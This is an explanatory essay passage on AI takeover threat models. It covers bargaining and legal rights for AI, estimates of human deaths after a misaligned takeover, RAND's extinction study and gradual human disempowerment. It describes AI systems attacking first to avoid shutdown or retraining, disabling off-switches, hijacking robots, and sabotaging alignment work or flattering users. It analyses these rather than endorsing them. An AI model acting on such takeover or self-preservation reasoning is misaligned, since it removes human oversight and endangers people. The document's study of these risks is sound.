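Horses had a comparative advantage too. *Learning more from horse employment history* gives the example of a horse that can plow one acre or haul 5 ton-miles of freight in a day, and a tractor that can plow five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. In the time each takes to plow an acre, the horse could haul 5 ton-miles and the tractor 10, so the horse has the comparative advantage in plowing. If the horse plows one acre, the tractor is free to haul another 10 ton-miles. But if hauling earns 50 cents per ton-mile and the horse costs $6 a day to keep, the farmer pays $6 to gain $5 and does better without the horse.

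For a long time, people who predicted the end of the working horse were wrong. A horse could pull about 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, but cheaper transport led people to ship far more goods. After the railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester, daily coaches fell from 29 in 1830 to one in 1833. Yet the number of transport horses in England quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, because passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations.

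The internal combustion engine was different because it eventually replaced horses in almost every job. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, by the US Department of Agriculture economist Csorba (1959), records that the number of horses and mules on American farms fell by about 87%, from almost 26 million in 1920 to under 3.4 million in 1958. Slaughterhouses took 6% of the animals that disappeared in 1940 and almost half of those that disappeared in 1956, mostly for pet food.

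Horses also took up land. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that farm draft animals consumed the output of about 22% of American harvested cropland between 1880 and 1920. Farmers who replaced horses with tractors could use that land for something else, so they gained more than the difference between a horse's work and a tractor's. Their choice was a small-scale version of the choice between *T* and *R*.

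The comparison with horses has limits. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, which made horses cheaper to feed but did not lower the cost of their shelter, veterinary care or the farmer's time. AI, by contrast, might lower the price of nearly everything people need. In the discussion under the horse essay, its author accepted that human wages could hold up if technology that makes people more productive advances fast enough compared with full automation. Unlike horses, people also own property, vote and can organize to defend their interests. These advantages help as long as human institutions have power, but they do not make human labor more valuable to an AI that has already taken over.

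### Why people do not trade with ants

People don't trade with ants, and this is often used to argue that a superintelligence wouldn't trade with humans. Grace (2023) thinks the reason is that people can't explain the job or the pay to ants, whereas an AI could explain both to humans. Ants could otherwise do valuable work, such as clearing pipes, driving pests off crops or mending cracks that human hands can't reach. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 as sugar. Grace guesses that for $5 a day they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria more cheaply than a human cleaner.

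Communication also makes simpler deals possible. If ants could understand an offer of honey in the garden in return for leaving the house, both sides would gain. Humans could similarly save an AI some trouble by getting out of its way. However, their cooperation is worth no more to the AI than the effort of removing them by force, which might be very little for a superintelligence. The deal also gives humans no claim to the place they gave up.

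Grace accepts that ants can do many things people can't, whereas AI systems may eventually do everything humans can. She doubts this will happen as soon as AI becomes powerful, and expects humans to keep some niche uses for a while. The ant comparison is therefore a poor reason to expect humans to become useless suddenly, but it does not show that they would stay useful.

### Rights for AI systems

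The best time to arrange a bargain is before an AI can take what it wants. Salib and Goldstein point out that companies own AI systems and have strong reason to switch off or retrain a system whose goals they dislike. A capable system would therefore have reason to attack first, and humans who expected this would have reason to do the same.

Their model is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each.

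A contract not to fight would not solve the problem, because the winner of a war could abolish the courts. A legal right not to be switched off would often fail too, because it only transfers value from humans to the AI. If a lone attacker gains 3,999 instead of 5,000, for example, humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000 to preserve peace, but there is only 3,999 to divide.

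Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. An AI could then invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. If each deal gives each side a payoff of 3, 1,667 deals give each side just over 5,000, more than either could gain by attacking.

This calculation treats later deals as worth as much as the first. With discounting, an endless series of deals is worth at most 3 / (1 − δ), where δ is now the discount factor from one deal to the next. That reaches 5,000 only if δ is at least 0.9994. Salib and Goldstein suggest that discounting would generally just require more deals, but if δ is 0.99, even trading forever is worth only 300. Many simultaneous deals could make up the difference, so peace requires a volume of trade that is large compared with what an attacker could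 seize.

Evidence suggests that trade reduces violence among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But people on both sides of these conflicts could produce things of value and could hurt the other side. Humans might not be able to do either once superintelligence exists.

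### How long a bargain could last

Threats could support a bargain after trade had lost most of its value. Salib and Goldstein consider a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side expects to end up with 40%, so both would prefer a settlement that gave each of them more than 40%. If the AI had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1% of resources, it would expect about 98%, leaving humans at most about 2% to bargain for. Because 2% is far more than humans need to survive, even a weak threat could be valuable, though it would do much less to give them influence over the future.

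The threat would have to remain credible. Salib and Goldstein suggest an off-switch that works only some of the time, or an automatic system that would cripple advanced chip production if an AI took over. Losing those chips might hurt the AI much more than it hurt people. But the AI would have good reason to disable any such system before attacking, or to build chip factories that the system couldn't reach.

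The main objection to the proposal is that these bargains last only while humans have something AI wants. Trade in existing resources ends once each side has what it values most, and human labor may lose its value as AI takes over more of the economy. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would then do little good, and that an AI could use its earnings to buy weapons or computing power until it no longer gained from trade or feared a war.

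To prevent this, they would attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, require them to disclose how they use computing power, and punish violations heavily. A system with property and income would have something to lose, so penalties could deter it. Like any threat, the penalties would work only while humans could enforce them.

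Salib and Goldstein argue that rights would still reduce the overall danger. In their model, a moderately powerful AI without rights is almost certain to come into conflict with humans, so at worst rights would delay the conflict. But the delay could turn a war that humans had some chance of winning into one they were sure to lose. Whether the delay is worth that risk depends on whether people would use the time to learn how to build an AI that keeps the peace even when it no longer benefits from doing so.

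## How humans could die after a takeover

If no bargain holds and misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power, people will have lost control of their future more or less by definition, but something further has to happen before they die. In Redwood Research's notes on the subject, Ryan Greenblatt considers three causes of death. AI systems might kill people to gain or keep power. They might expand industry so far that nobody could live alongside it. Or they might have goals that people's deaths would directly satisfy.

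### Killing to win power or keep it

The number of deaths during the takeover depends largely on how strong the AI is. A system with an overwhelming advantage might need to kill almost nobody. A weaker one might have to carry out threats to make people back down, or might have no gentler way to stop them resisting. Failed attempts could also kill many people. Greenblatt adds that having more rogue systems makes it more likely that at least one would gain from mass death. Safeguards that only delay a takeover might therefore still save many lives. But an AI that temporarily relies on human allies has a reason to kill fewer people.

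AI systems might also fight each other. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, considers such a conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A system fighting an equal could lose a lot from even a short delay, so it might seize resources that people need to live. Soares expects a single system to gain a decisive advantage so quickly that any such fight would be short. If he is right, one of the better reasons to expect extinction becomes weaker.

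An AI might kill people even after taking over because, Soares warns, they could still build a rival superintelligence. Killing them seems easier to him than watching everyone indefinitely while clever people try to evade the surveillance. Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilization could use far less than a trillionth of its resources to cut the chance of serious trouble from humans to far less than one in a billion. Another commenter suggests that several superintelligent guards for every person would need few resources compared with keeping that person's body running.

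Both arguments can be right at different times. Just after a takeover, an AI might have few robots and depend on data centers that people could still damage, so a rival superintelligence would be a real danger. Some years later, it could have guards everywhere. Soares's argument is strongest in the early period, which might be brief but could still be long enough for humans to go extinct.

### Industry that leaves no room for people

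On the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025, Soares described very smart machines rearranging the world for their own strange purposes, and added that "we die as a side effect." This doesn't require hatred, or even a plan that mentions people. But a superintelligence would foresee the deaths and go ahead because it had no reason to prefer a different plan.

Heat is the simplest way this could happen. Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, which Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. Radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature. Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight, and its average surface temperature is about 288 kelvin, or 15°C. If industry adds a fraction *f* to the absorbed sunlight, then roughly

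(new temperature / 288)⁴ = 1 + *f*

Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, counting all the fuel it burns, and the heat this releases raises Earth's average temperature by about a hundredth of a degree. A thousand times as much energy use would raise it by about 11°C, and ten thousand times as much by about 80°C, which would kill nearly everyone without artificial shelter. Industry that doubled every year would grow a thousandfold in about ten years and reach ten thousand times its original size a little over three years later. If it doubled every month, the first stage would take about ten months and the second a little over three.

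The calculation leaves out feedbacks such as extra water vapor, which would make the warming worse. It also applies only to energy that Earth would not have absorbed anyway, such as energy from fusion reactors or from solar collectors in space that beam power down. But it shows how quickly a growing industry could go from causing severe climate change to making the surface unlivable. If people had already lost control, only the AI systems could stop the growth or move it off the planet.

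Food might run out before the heat became lethal. Crops need large areas of sunlit ground, and a solar panel on the same ground captures far more usable energy than the crops would. Amadori and colleagues describe the view that an uncontrolled superintelligence would eventually choose to divert resources away from human use. Farmland and fresh water would be obvious examples.

The AI might also take the biosphere apart for fuel or materials. Soares suggests that the extra energy could help an AI launch its spacecraft sooner and reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of range. Christiano agrees that the energy would speed up expansion, but thinks the time saved would be negligible compared with the time an AI would lose by keeping Earth livable. He therefore thinks a ruined climate is a much more plausible cause of death than a shell of collectors blocking the Sun.

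Some AI systems might not want to expand quickly, perhaps because they dislike change. Greenblatt doubts this would protect people much. If several systems shared power and even one wanted rapid growth, the others would have to fight it or reach an agreement with it. Slower activities could kill people too. The better protection is that keeping people alive would take only a tiny share of a superintelligence's resources, so a slight reason to do so might be enough.

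### Deaths that an AI wants

Humans appear constantly in the data that AI systems learn from, so a system could end up with goals specifically about people, and pursuing some of those goals might kill them. Greenblatt's example is an AI that rewires everyone's brain to make them approve of it, which he counts as killing them if it turns them into extremely different people. An AI might also harm people to put pressure on another powerful agent that cared about them.

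He considers such motives unlikely. A system that learned a distorted goal involving people would probably, on reflection, want something more general than a particular fate for the humans alive at the time. Christiano gives more weight to preferences that conflict with human survival. An AI might want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data center, or might not like humans very much.

Christiano also points out that sparing people would take so few resources that an AI's slight fondness for humans, or slight dislike of them, would matter more than the resources. Optimists who rely on how little sparing people would take therefore need to explain why fondness is more likely than dislike. The best available reason is that developers train AI systems to help people, which should make fondness more common, though nobody has shown that this would remain true of a superintelligence.

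### Greenblatt's estimates

In 2025 Greenblatt put rough numbers on each cause. All of them assume that a takeover has already happened.

| Cause of death | Chance that everyone dies | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a high share of people die |
| The AI's own wish to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people dead in expectation |
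| All causes | About 25% | About 50% of people dead in expectation |

The figures for the takeover itself apply to cases in which industrial expansion does not kill everyone.

Greenblatt's estimate for industrial expansion starts from an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He lowers the chance that this motive is not enough from 20% to 15%, because in perhaps 30% of cases it would be much stronger. This gives a 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, chance that people are protected, and leaves about a 28% chance of unrestrained expansion. He reduces the 28% to 25% because some AI systems might not want to expand quickly. In that 25% of cases, a high share of people die, and in more than half of them everyone does.

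Adding the three chances of extinction gives 24%, which he rounds to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, so the expected share of deaths is

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%

This is an average over very different outcomes. It does not mean that the most likely result is the death of half of humanity.

These are one researcher's judgments, not based on experiments, from notes he calls "pretty low-effort." Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says that no scientific method can determine the odds of AI killing off humanity, and that people who give a probability of "doom" often have different outcomes in mind.

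Greenblatt's results depend partly on how he defines extinction. He counts an extinction only if the takeover causes it within 300 years. He treats people who agree to be uploaded as still alive, so *Homo sapiens* could disappear without an extinction in his sense. But he would count it as an extinction if an AI forcibly rewired everyone, even if their bodies stayed alive.

Other rough guesses are somewhat higher. In a reply to Soares, Christiano gave about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths. Another commenter on the same essay gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two-in-three chance that it would kill everyone. Together these make extinction about 33% likely after a takeover. The commenter later said that both outcomes seemed notably less likely than before.

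### Where the near-certainty comes from

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence will have both a reason and the ability to kill everyone, and therefore will. Their forecast starts when someone builds it, and according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they consider losing control of it the default outcome. Greenblatt's 25% starts later because it assumes a takeover has happened. To compare the two forecasts, one has to multiply his figure by the chance of a takeover. Someone who thought a takeover 40% likely would get a 10% chance of extinction by this route. Even if a takeover were certain, the chance would be only 25%.

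Most of the remaining gap comes from the chance that an AI has some reason to keep people alive. Greenblatt puts this chance at 85%, while the skeptical commenter on his notes would allow at most 15%. Using 15% and leaving every other number unchanged raises the chance that nothing holds back the expansion from about 28% to about 87%.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes caring about people in the right way as a narrow target, so an AI could care a little and still miss it. The book's argument therefore doesn't require that an AI be incapable of caring about people.

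In an exchange with Christiano, Soares says that *But why would the AI kill us?* addresses only an AI that is completely indifferent to people. He accepts that the wider forecast also needs an argument that the AI won't care about us at all, which the essay does not try to give. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he expects such an AI to build an improved version of humanity, which he counts as killing us.

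Greenblatt would also count most forced redesigns as death, but he puts only a 4% chance on extinction caused by an AI's wish to kill or alter people. He and Soares disagree less about what counts as death than about what an AI that cared slightly about people would do. Greenblatt thinks it would usually leave existing people alive, while Soares thinks it would usually remake them.

Another participant objected that a writer who thinks people might survive with a small share of resources should not tell the public that everyone will almost certainly die. Soares replied that every plausible future he sees for humanity involves something he would count as death. He does not claim high confidence that people won't end up in something like an alien zoo, and says he has thought little about the details because he cares more about who shapes the rest of the universe. That is a reasonable priority,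 but his near-certainty about extinction is a weaker guide than it sounds, because his reasons for expecting everyone to die are much less developed than his reasons for expecting humans to lose the future.

### Why killing everyone is hard

The argument that human extinction would be physically difficult to cause does not depend on guesses about an AI's motives. RAND, an American research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study in 2025 of whether AI could cause extinction. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

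The team examined nuclear war, disease and deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that even using every nuclear weapon in the world would probably leave survivors, because people are so numerous and live so far apart. They could not show that disease was a likely route to extinction, but they could not rule it out either. A pandemic that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To kill everyone, an AI would also have to reach communities that had cut themselves off.

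The climate scenario came closest to refuting the RAND researchers' hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would leave some habitable places, such as the poles, but far stronger greenhouse gases could leave none. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study as calling this "a true extinction threat," though the researchers could not say what difference AI would make.

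According to the study, an AI would need four things to carry out any of these scenarios:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it, and to hide what it was doing; and
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these four would fail. Vermeer also thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all of them, perhaps without meaning to. The first, an objective of causing extinction, is easier to satisfy than it may sound, because extinction does not have to be the AI's ultimate goal. A system whose only ultimate goal was to make paperclips could adopt extinction as an objective if it concluded, as Soares does, that surviving humans might build a rival.

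The last requirement limits how soon an AI could kill most people. If it did so today, the power stations and data centers it runs on would soon stop working. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues similarly argued in *Noema* in 2023 that a superintelligence would have good reason to keep people alive, because they supply its energy, chips and repairs. It could do without them only if mining, shipping, power generation, chip manufacturing and construction were all fully automated. The four researchers expected this to take a long time, with each major step giving people an opportunity to intervene.

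These opportunities may be fewer than they hoped. In a separate paper on robotics, researchers at RAND raise the possibility that a single software update could put millions of robots already in use under a hostile AI's control. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to automate each step, so people might pass up every chance to stop. Even so, the argument implies that a sensible AI would not try to kill everyone until it could run an economy without them.

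Richards and colleagues also reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. As a counterexample, they cite the rapid spread of plants about 370 million years ago, which changed the atmosphere and probably helped to cause the loss of three-quarters of all species. Many of the lost species were more intelligent than plants. But the example also supports the fear of industrial expansion, since the plants did this harm unintentionally, simply by growing.

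Vermeer writes that none of the RAND team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident, but the team examined only three hazards, and industry that overheats the planet was not one of them. An AI could kill people that way without intending to, if it had enough factories and didn't care about the consequences.

### How many links the argument needs

A disaster has to pass through many stages before it becomes an extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki lay these out as a chain, beginning with a hazard that involves AI. For extinction, it has six links:

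1. The hazard has serious effects in the real world.
2. Those effects spread widely.
3. Attempts to stop them fail.
4. The damage becomes a catastrophe for civilization as a whole.
5. Survivors fail to protect themselves or recover.
6. The last human dies.

Each link needs its own evidence. The links can overlap, and humans could go extinct during the catastrophe itself rather than after a failed recovery.

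A long chain can make a conclusion unlikely even if every link looks plausible. If each of the six links has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones have held, the whole chain has about a 26% chance of holding (0.8⁶). That falls to under 2% if each link has a 50% chance, and rises to about 74% if each has a 95% chance. Small differences in confidence about each link can therefore produce very different forecasts.

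Safeguards that look separate may depend on the same equipment. Hospitals, emergency services and the people monitoring AI systems might all need the same electricity grid and communications network. If both failed, attempts to stop the damage and attempts to recover from it could fail together. Multiplying each safeguard's usual chance of failure, without considering what had already gone wrong, would then make extinction look far less likely than it was.

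A takeover would have the same effect on a much larger scale. If misaligned AI systems hold effectively all power, human attempts to stop them have already failed, and people are unlikely to recover by their own efforts. The first three links may therefore be in place before the question of how many people die arises, and Greenblatt's 25% applies only once they are. An argument that starts with today's AI systems also has to support those earlier links, which helps to explain why the forecasts that Vermeer cites often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at between 0 and 10%.

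### An AI that is already in control

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns about threats to humanity, answered the RAND study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It sees no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to the three hazards RAND chose. Its main objection is that RAND looked for a single campaign that kills everyone, whereas conquerors usually take control first. In May 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the country's nine million. Once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

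The Dutch example shows that taking control can require very few deaths, but not that extinction follows, since nearly all of those nine million people survived the surrender. The occupation ended after five years because other countries defeated Germany, but after a complete AI takeover there would be no outside army to do the same.

A takeover would remove most of the obstacles that RAND identified. An AI that ran the world's industry would already control the physical systems it needed and could replace human maintainers with machines. It would have little reason to hide or deceive, because nobody could stop it. Of RAND's four requirements, only the aim of causing human extinction would remain, and waste heat from industry could kill people even without that aim.

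Isolation would also protect people less. A remote village can wait out a pandemic, but not a permanent change in the climate, and it couldn't count on escaping an AI that had centuries to look for it. The RAND researchers accept that a small surviving population would be much more vulnerable to the next disaster, so extinction could follow long after an event that people survived.

One reader of the Observatory's reply objected that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and that a good rebuttal should describe a tool that RAND had missed. Another reader also asked for a concrete example. Someone answered the first reader that an AI in control would be in no hurry, since it could have billions of years to carry out its plan.

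Having so much time makes extinction easier to achieve but also gives an AI less reason to seek it. An AI has reason to kill people for power only while it might still lose, and people would pose little threat to a system that had been secure for a century. The remaining dangers would be that industry expands without regard for people, or that the AI has goals their deaths would satisfy. RAND's finding that extinction is hard is therefore most reassuring about the period before a takeover, when AI systems are weaker and still depend on human labor. The measures Vermeer recommends, which include fewer nuclear weapons, tighter limits on powerful greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics, would also do the most good in that period and would offer very little protection against an AI that already controlled the factories.

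## How humans could lose control without dying

On Greenblatt's figures, at least some people would survive in about three out of four AI takeovers, but they might never regain any influence over their future. People could also lose that influence without a takeover, by agreeing to hand decisions to AI systems one at a time until they could no longer take them back. Researchers call this slower process gradual disempowerment.

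### Survivors of a sudden takeover

In *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, the philosopher Leonard Dung concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. His first two premises are that AI capable of this is practically possible by then and that competition will lead someone to build it. The other two are that some of this AI will be misaligned, because alignment is hard, and that misaligned systems will seek power, because power is useful for most goals. These last two repeat the argument about goals and instrumental convergence, so they share its weaknesses. Dung also counts extinction as a form of disempowerment, so his conclusion could be true whether or not anyone survives.

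Survivors could have food, medicine and even elected town councils while an AI made every important decision. This might last because the AI would control the weapons and factories, and it could guard every person with a tiny share of its resources. People might regain influence if the AI chose to give it back, or if rival AI systems came into conflict and one of them needed human allies, but they could do little to bring about either.

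### Why institutions might stop serving people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known account of the gradual route. It starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These institutions also depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

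AI could remove the dependence in each case:

- Companies pay wages because they need workers, and workers' spending then directs what companies make. If AI does the work, less money passes through workers' hands.
- Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers. A government that can do without them has less reason to keep their consent.
- People create and pass on culture, so ideas that ruin those who hold them tend to spread less. AI systems could spread such ideas without suffering the consequences.

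Some institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, such as addictive entertainment, and AI could pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff do.

When people lose influence in one area, their defenses in another weaken. Companies with more money can buy more political influence, and AI-made culture can change what voters want. Fixing a problem in one area can also weaken people's position in another. If a government taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their wages, those people come to rely on the government for everything and have nothing to fall back on if it stops serving them.

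*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions the argument's assumption that institutions now serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes. If they don't, people have less influence to lose, but are also less able to defend what they have.

### A state that can do without its citizens

Suppose a government raises 100 units of revenue a year, 80 from workers and 20 from companies. A strike by half the workers would cost it 40 units. Twenty years later, AI companies pay 95 units and workers pay 5, so the same strike would cost 2.5. The government has also replaced most of its soldiers and police with machines. It now needs only a few operators to carry out an order to clear a square by force, which once took thousands of people, some of whom might have refused.

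The country still holds elections. One year, a company that pays 10 units in tax wants to cool its data centers with river water that farms use, and threatens to move abroad if it can't. The government needs nothing from the farmers except their votes. Ministers ask an AI system to assess the options, and it correctly reports that losing the company would mean lower benefit payments for everyone. Most voters live on those payments, so they side with the company. Nobody has abolished any rights, but each later dispute goes the same way because voters still depend on those payments.

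Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that no longer needs its citizens' labor to states that live on oil revenue, whose rulers often need their citizens' consent less. Norway is an exception, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and its people still work and pay taxes. It is evidence that strong institutions can survive a large source of outside income, but not that they could survive if the state no longer needed anyone's labor.

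### Ownership, votes and advice

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose power this way but doubts that everyone would. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do, competition might push their wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything above that. Humans with money would still decide which cultural products sell.

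Davidson's strongest point is that, if alignment works, the few dozen people who lead the main governments and AI companies should be able to agree on how to prevent a loss of control. They can have truthful advisers far more capable than any human, who would tell them that they were about to lose control, and agreement should be possible in a group that small whose members deal with one another repeatedly. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power even though alignment is solved is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of human power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

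Defenders of the argument reply that ownership is worth only what courts and police will enforce. Today, a worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a single change in the law could ruin someone who lives entirely on investments. People can also keep formal authority after losing real power. British officials still collect taxes in the monarch's name, but the monarch has almost no say in how the government spends them. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, points out that English aristocrats owned the land and had political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the wealth it created.

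The aristocrats are a better comparison than the monarchs. Parliament's side executed Charles I after a civil war, and James II lost his throne to an invasion that leading politicians had invited. Both cases are closer to a takeover than to a gradual loss of power that nobody resisted.

Good advice might not be enough either. Governments have had detailed scientific warnings about climate change for decades but have done less than scientists recommended. A ministry's AI adviser might also serve the ministry rather than the minister or the voters. And a citizen with one cheap AI adviser would be arguing against thousands of better ones.

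Davidson also builds the best case he can against his own view. In this scenario, around 20 companies develop frontier AI and hundreds more adapt it for customers. People gradually come to accept AI systems spending some resources on their own goals. Truthful advisers are available, but most people prefer ones that flatter them and play down the long-term risk. Davidson finds this case more convincing than he expected, but he doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long while millions of AI systems were working on alignment. They would probably either solve the problem or turn out to be sabotaging the work, which would bring back the danger of a takeover.

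### The price of staying in charge

Much of this disagreement is about whether keeping humans in control delays a group once or slows its growth permanently. Suppose two rival groups have equal resources that double every year. If one group pauses for a month to make sure that its AI is loyal, its share of their combined resources falls from 50% to about 49% and stays there. But if human oversight permanently slows its growth, so that its resources double every 13 months instead of every 12, its share falls to 37% after ten years and 17% after 30.

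Optimists expect keeping humans in control to be roughly a one-time disadvantage, because a loyal AI could compete as hard as any rival and let its owners decide later what to do with the gains. Pessimists answer that people would need to check each new generation of AI, and that a company whose managers take a day to approve a plan will lose to one whose machines decide in seconds. The optimists' approach keeps the disadvantage small by giving people very little to do, so human control depends almost entirely on the AI remaining loyal. Rivals could also agree to share the burden of oversight so that neither falls behind.

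### Revolts and differences between countries

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios treat the public as passive. The scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but omit feedback that would slow it down. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. The workers AI threatens today are often highly skilled and may be better at organizing. Screenwriters have already gone on strike for rules on AI, and some opponents of AI have tried to poison its training data.

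Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers often had little lasting direct effect. The worked example suggests that later protesters could have even less effect, since strikes and mutinies work only while a government needs workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues expect that an AI-run security force could contain a revolution. Resistance is still a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but it would have to succeed early.

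Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union regulates AI more strictly and protects workers better than the United States does, while the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies use it. One region might therefore keep people in charge after another had failed to. Whether it could continue would again depend on how much oversight slowed its growth, because a region that fell behind economically might eventually be unable to defend itself.

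### How much people already delegate

People already hand some of their thinking and writing to AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) notes that workers use AI assistants to help make decisions, and that members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use them to help write speeches. It also cites anecdotal reports of people who have come to rely on an assistant to get through the day.

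These examples show people delegating work to AI, but not that humanity is losing control. A politician can still rewrite or reject a draft speech, and an engineer who directs ten AI agents may have more influence over a product than one who types every line. To measure a loss of influence, researchers would need to know how often people reject AI proposals, whether they understand what they approve, and how long it would take them to adapt if they lost access to AI.

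### Attempts to measure lost influence

In 2026, several researchers tried to define what such a measurement should cover. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, RAND, 2026) uses the idea of a decisive coalition, a group that gets its way whenever its members agree. The coalition is minimal if losing any one member would end this power. The paper proposes tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

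In a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three can settle a question, so there are ten minimal coalitions. If the committee gives votes to four AI systems, a majority becomes five out of nine, and only one of the 126 minimal coalitions is entirely human. The people all keep their votes, but they can now settle a question without AI support only if all five agree.

Moon and Boudreaux call this AI enfranchisement. People can also lose influence when fewer of them take part in decisions, or when an AI controls which options reach them. In one end state of their model, a single minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could be one human dictator, so who belongs to it matters as much as its size.

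*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one person and an AI adviser. It measures disempowerment at time *t* as

disempowerment = value attainable alone at the start − expected value with the adviser

Both values are based on the person's original goals. If someone could have achieved 60 alone and can expect 75 with the adviser, the result is −15, which is a gain. But a person might do well by following advice and still become unable to manage without it, so the model separately tracks what the person could achieve while ignoring the adviser. The model leaves out the possibility that the adviser changes the person's goals.

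Sharma and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million conversations between Claude and real users, looking for ones that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgments or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some conversations, Claude wrote complete romantic messages that users seemed to send unchanged, and some users later regretted sending what it had written.

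In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the mix of users who gave ratings may have changed. Users also rated these cases more favorably than average. This matters for the gradual route because companies that compete for approval could encourage dependence that users would regret. However, the study concerns individual choices, and people could make many bad personal decisions without humanity losing control of its institutions.

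Loss of control may be hardest to detect in armed forces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that the changes could be too subtle to notice until people have already given up their authority. It calls for a formal definition of loss of control and for studies that follow military systems over time.

### What would make the loss permanent

Like a claim of permanent collapse, a claim that people have lost their influence for good must explain why they could not recover it. Sahoo (2026) offers one explanation in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*. Public outrage over selected issues makes human deliberation look inefficient, so officials delegate more to AI systems. People then lose the skills they would need to challenge those systems, which makes further delegation look sensible. For example,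 the staff of a tax office could take back the work in the first year. After 20 years, the last employee who knew how to do it may have retired, and the tax code may have become too complicated for any person to apply.

People could never regain control of an AI-run economy if they permanently lost the ability to interrupt it without starving, the force or bargaining power to get their orders followed, or the desire for control. Lost skills alone would rarely make the loss of control permanent, because people can relearn them.

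Permanent disempowerment requires people's chance of regaining control to shrink quickly. If they had a steady 1% chance each decade, the chance that they would still be powerless after 10,000 years would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If the chance began at 10% and halved every decade, they would have about an 81% chance of never regaining control. The chance could shrink that quickly if AI systems grew steadily stronger while human skills declined.

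Davidson expects people to notice the problem as it develops and respond with better knowledge and AI than they have now. This is reasonable if people can still respond by the time they stop being complacent. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations test whether they could restore human decision-making and keep the expertise needed to do it. For instance, a government could run its benefits system without AI for a week each year and record what failed.

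### Whether a comfortable life without influence is a catastrophe

Some people would not regard losing control as a disaster. Davidson argues that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to aligned AI that would govern better. Others compare humanity to the aristocracy, whose loss of power was no tragedy for the world as a whole. Losing an ability can also be harmless. Sharma and colleagues do not count people as disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation.

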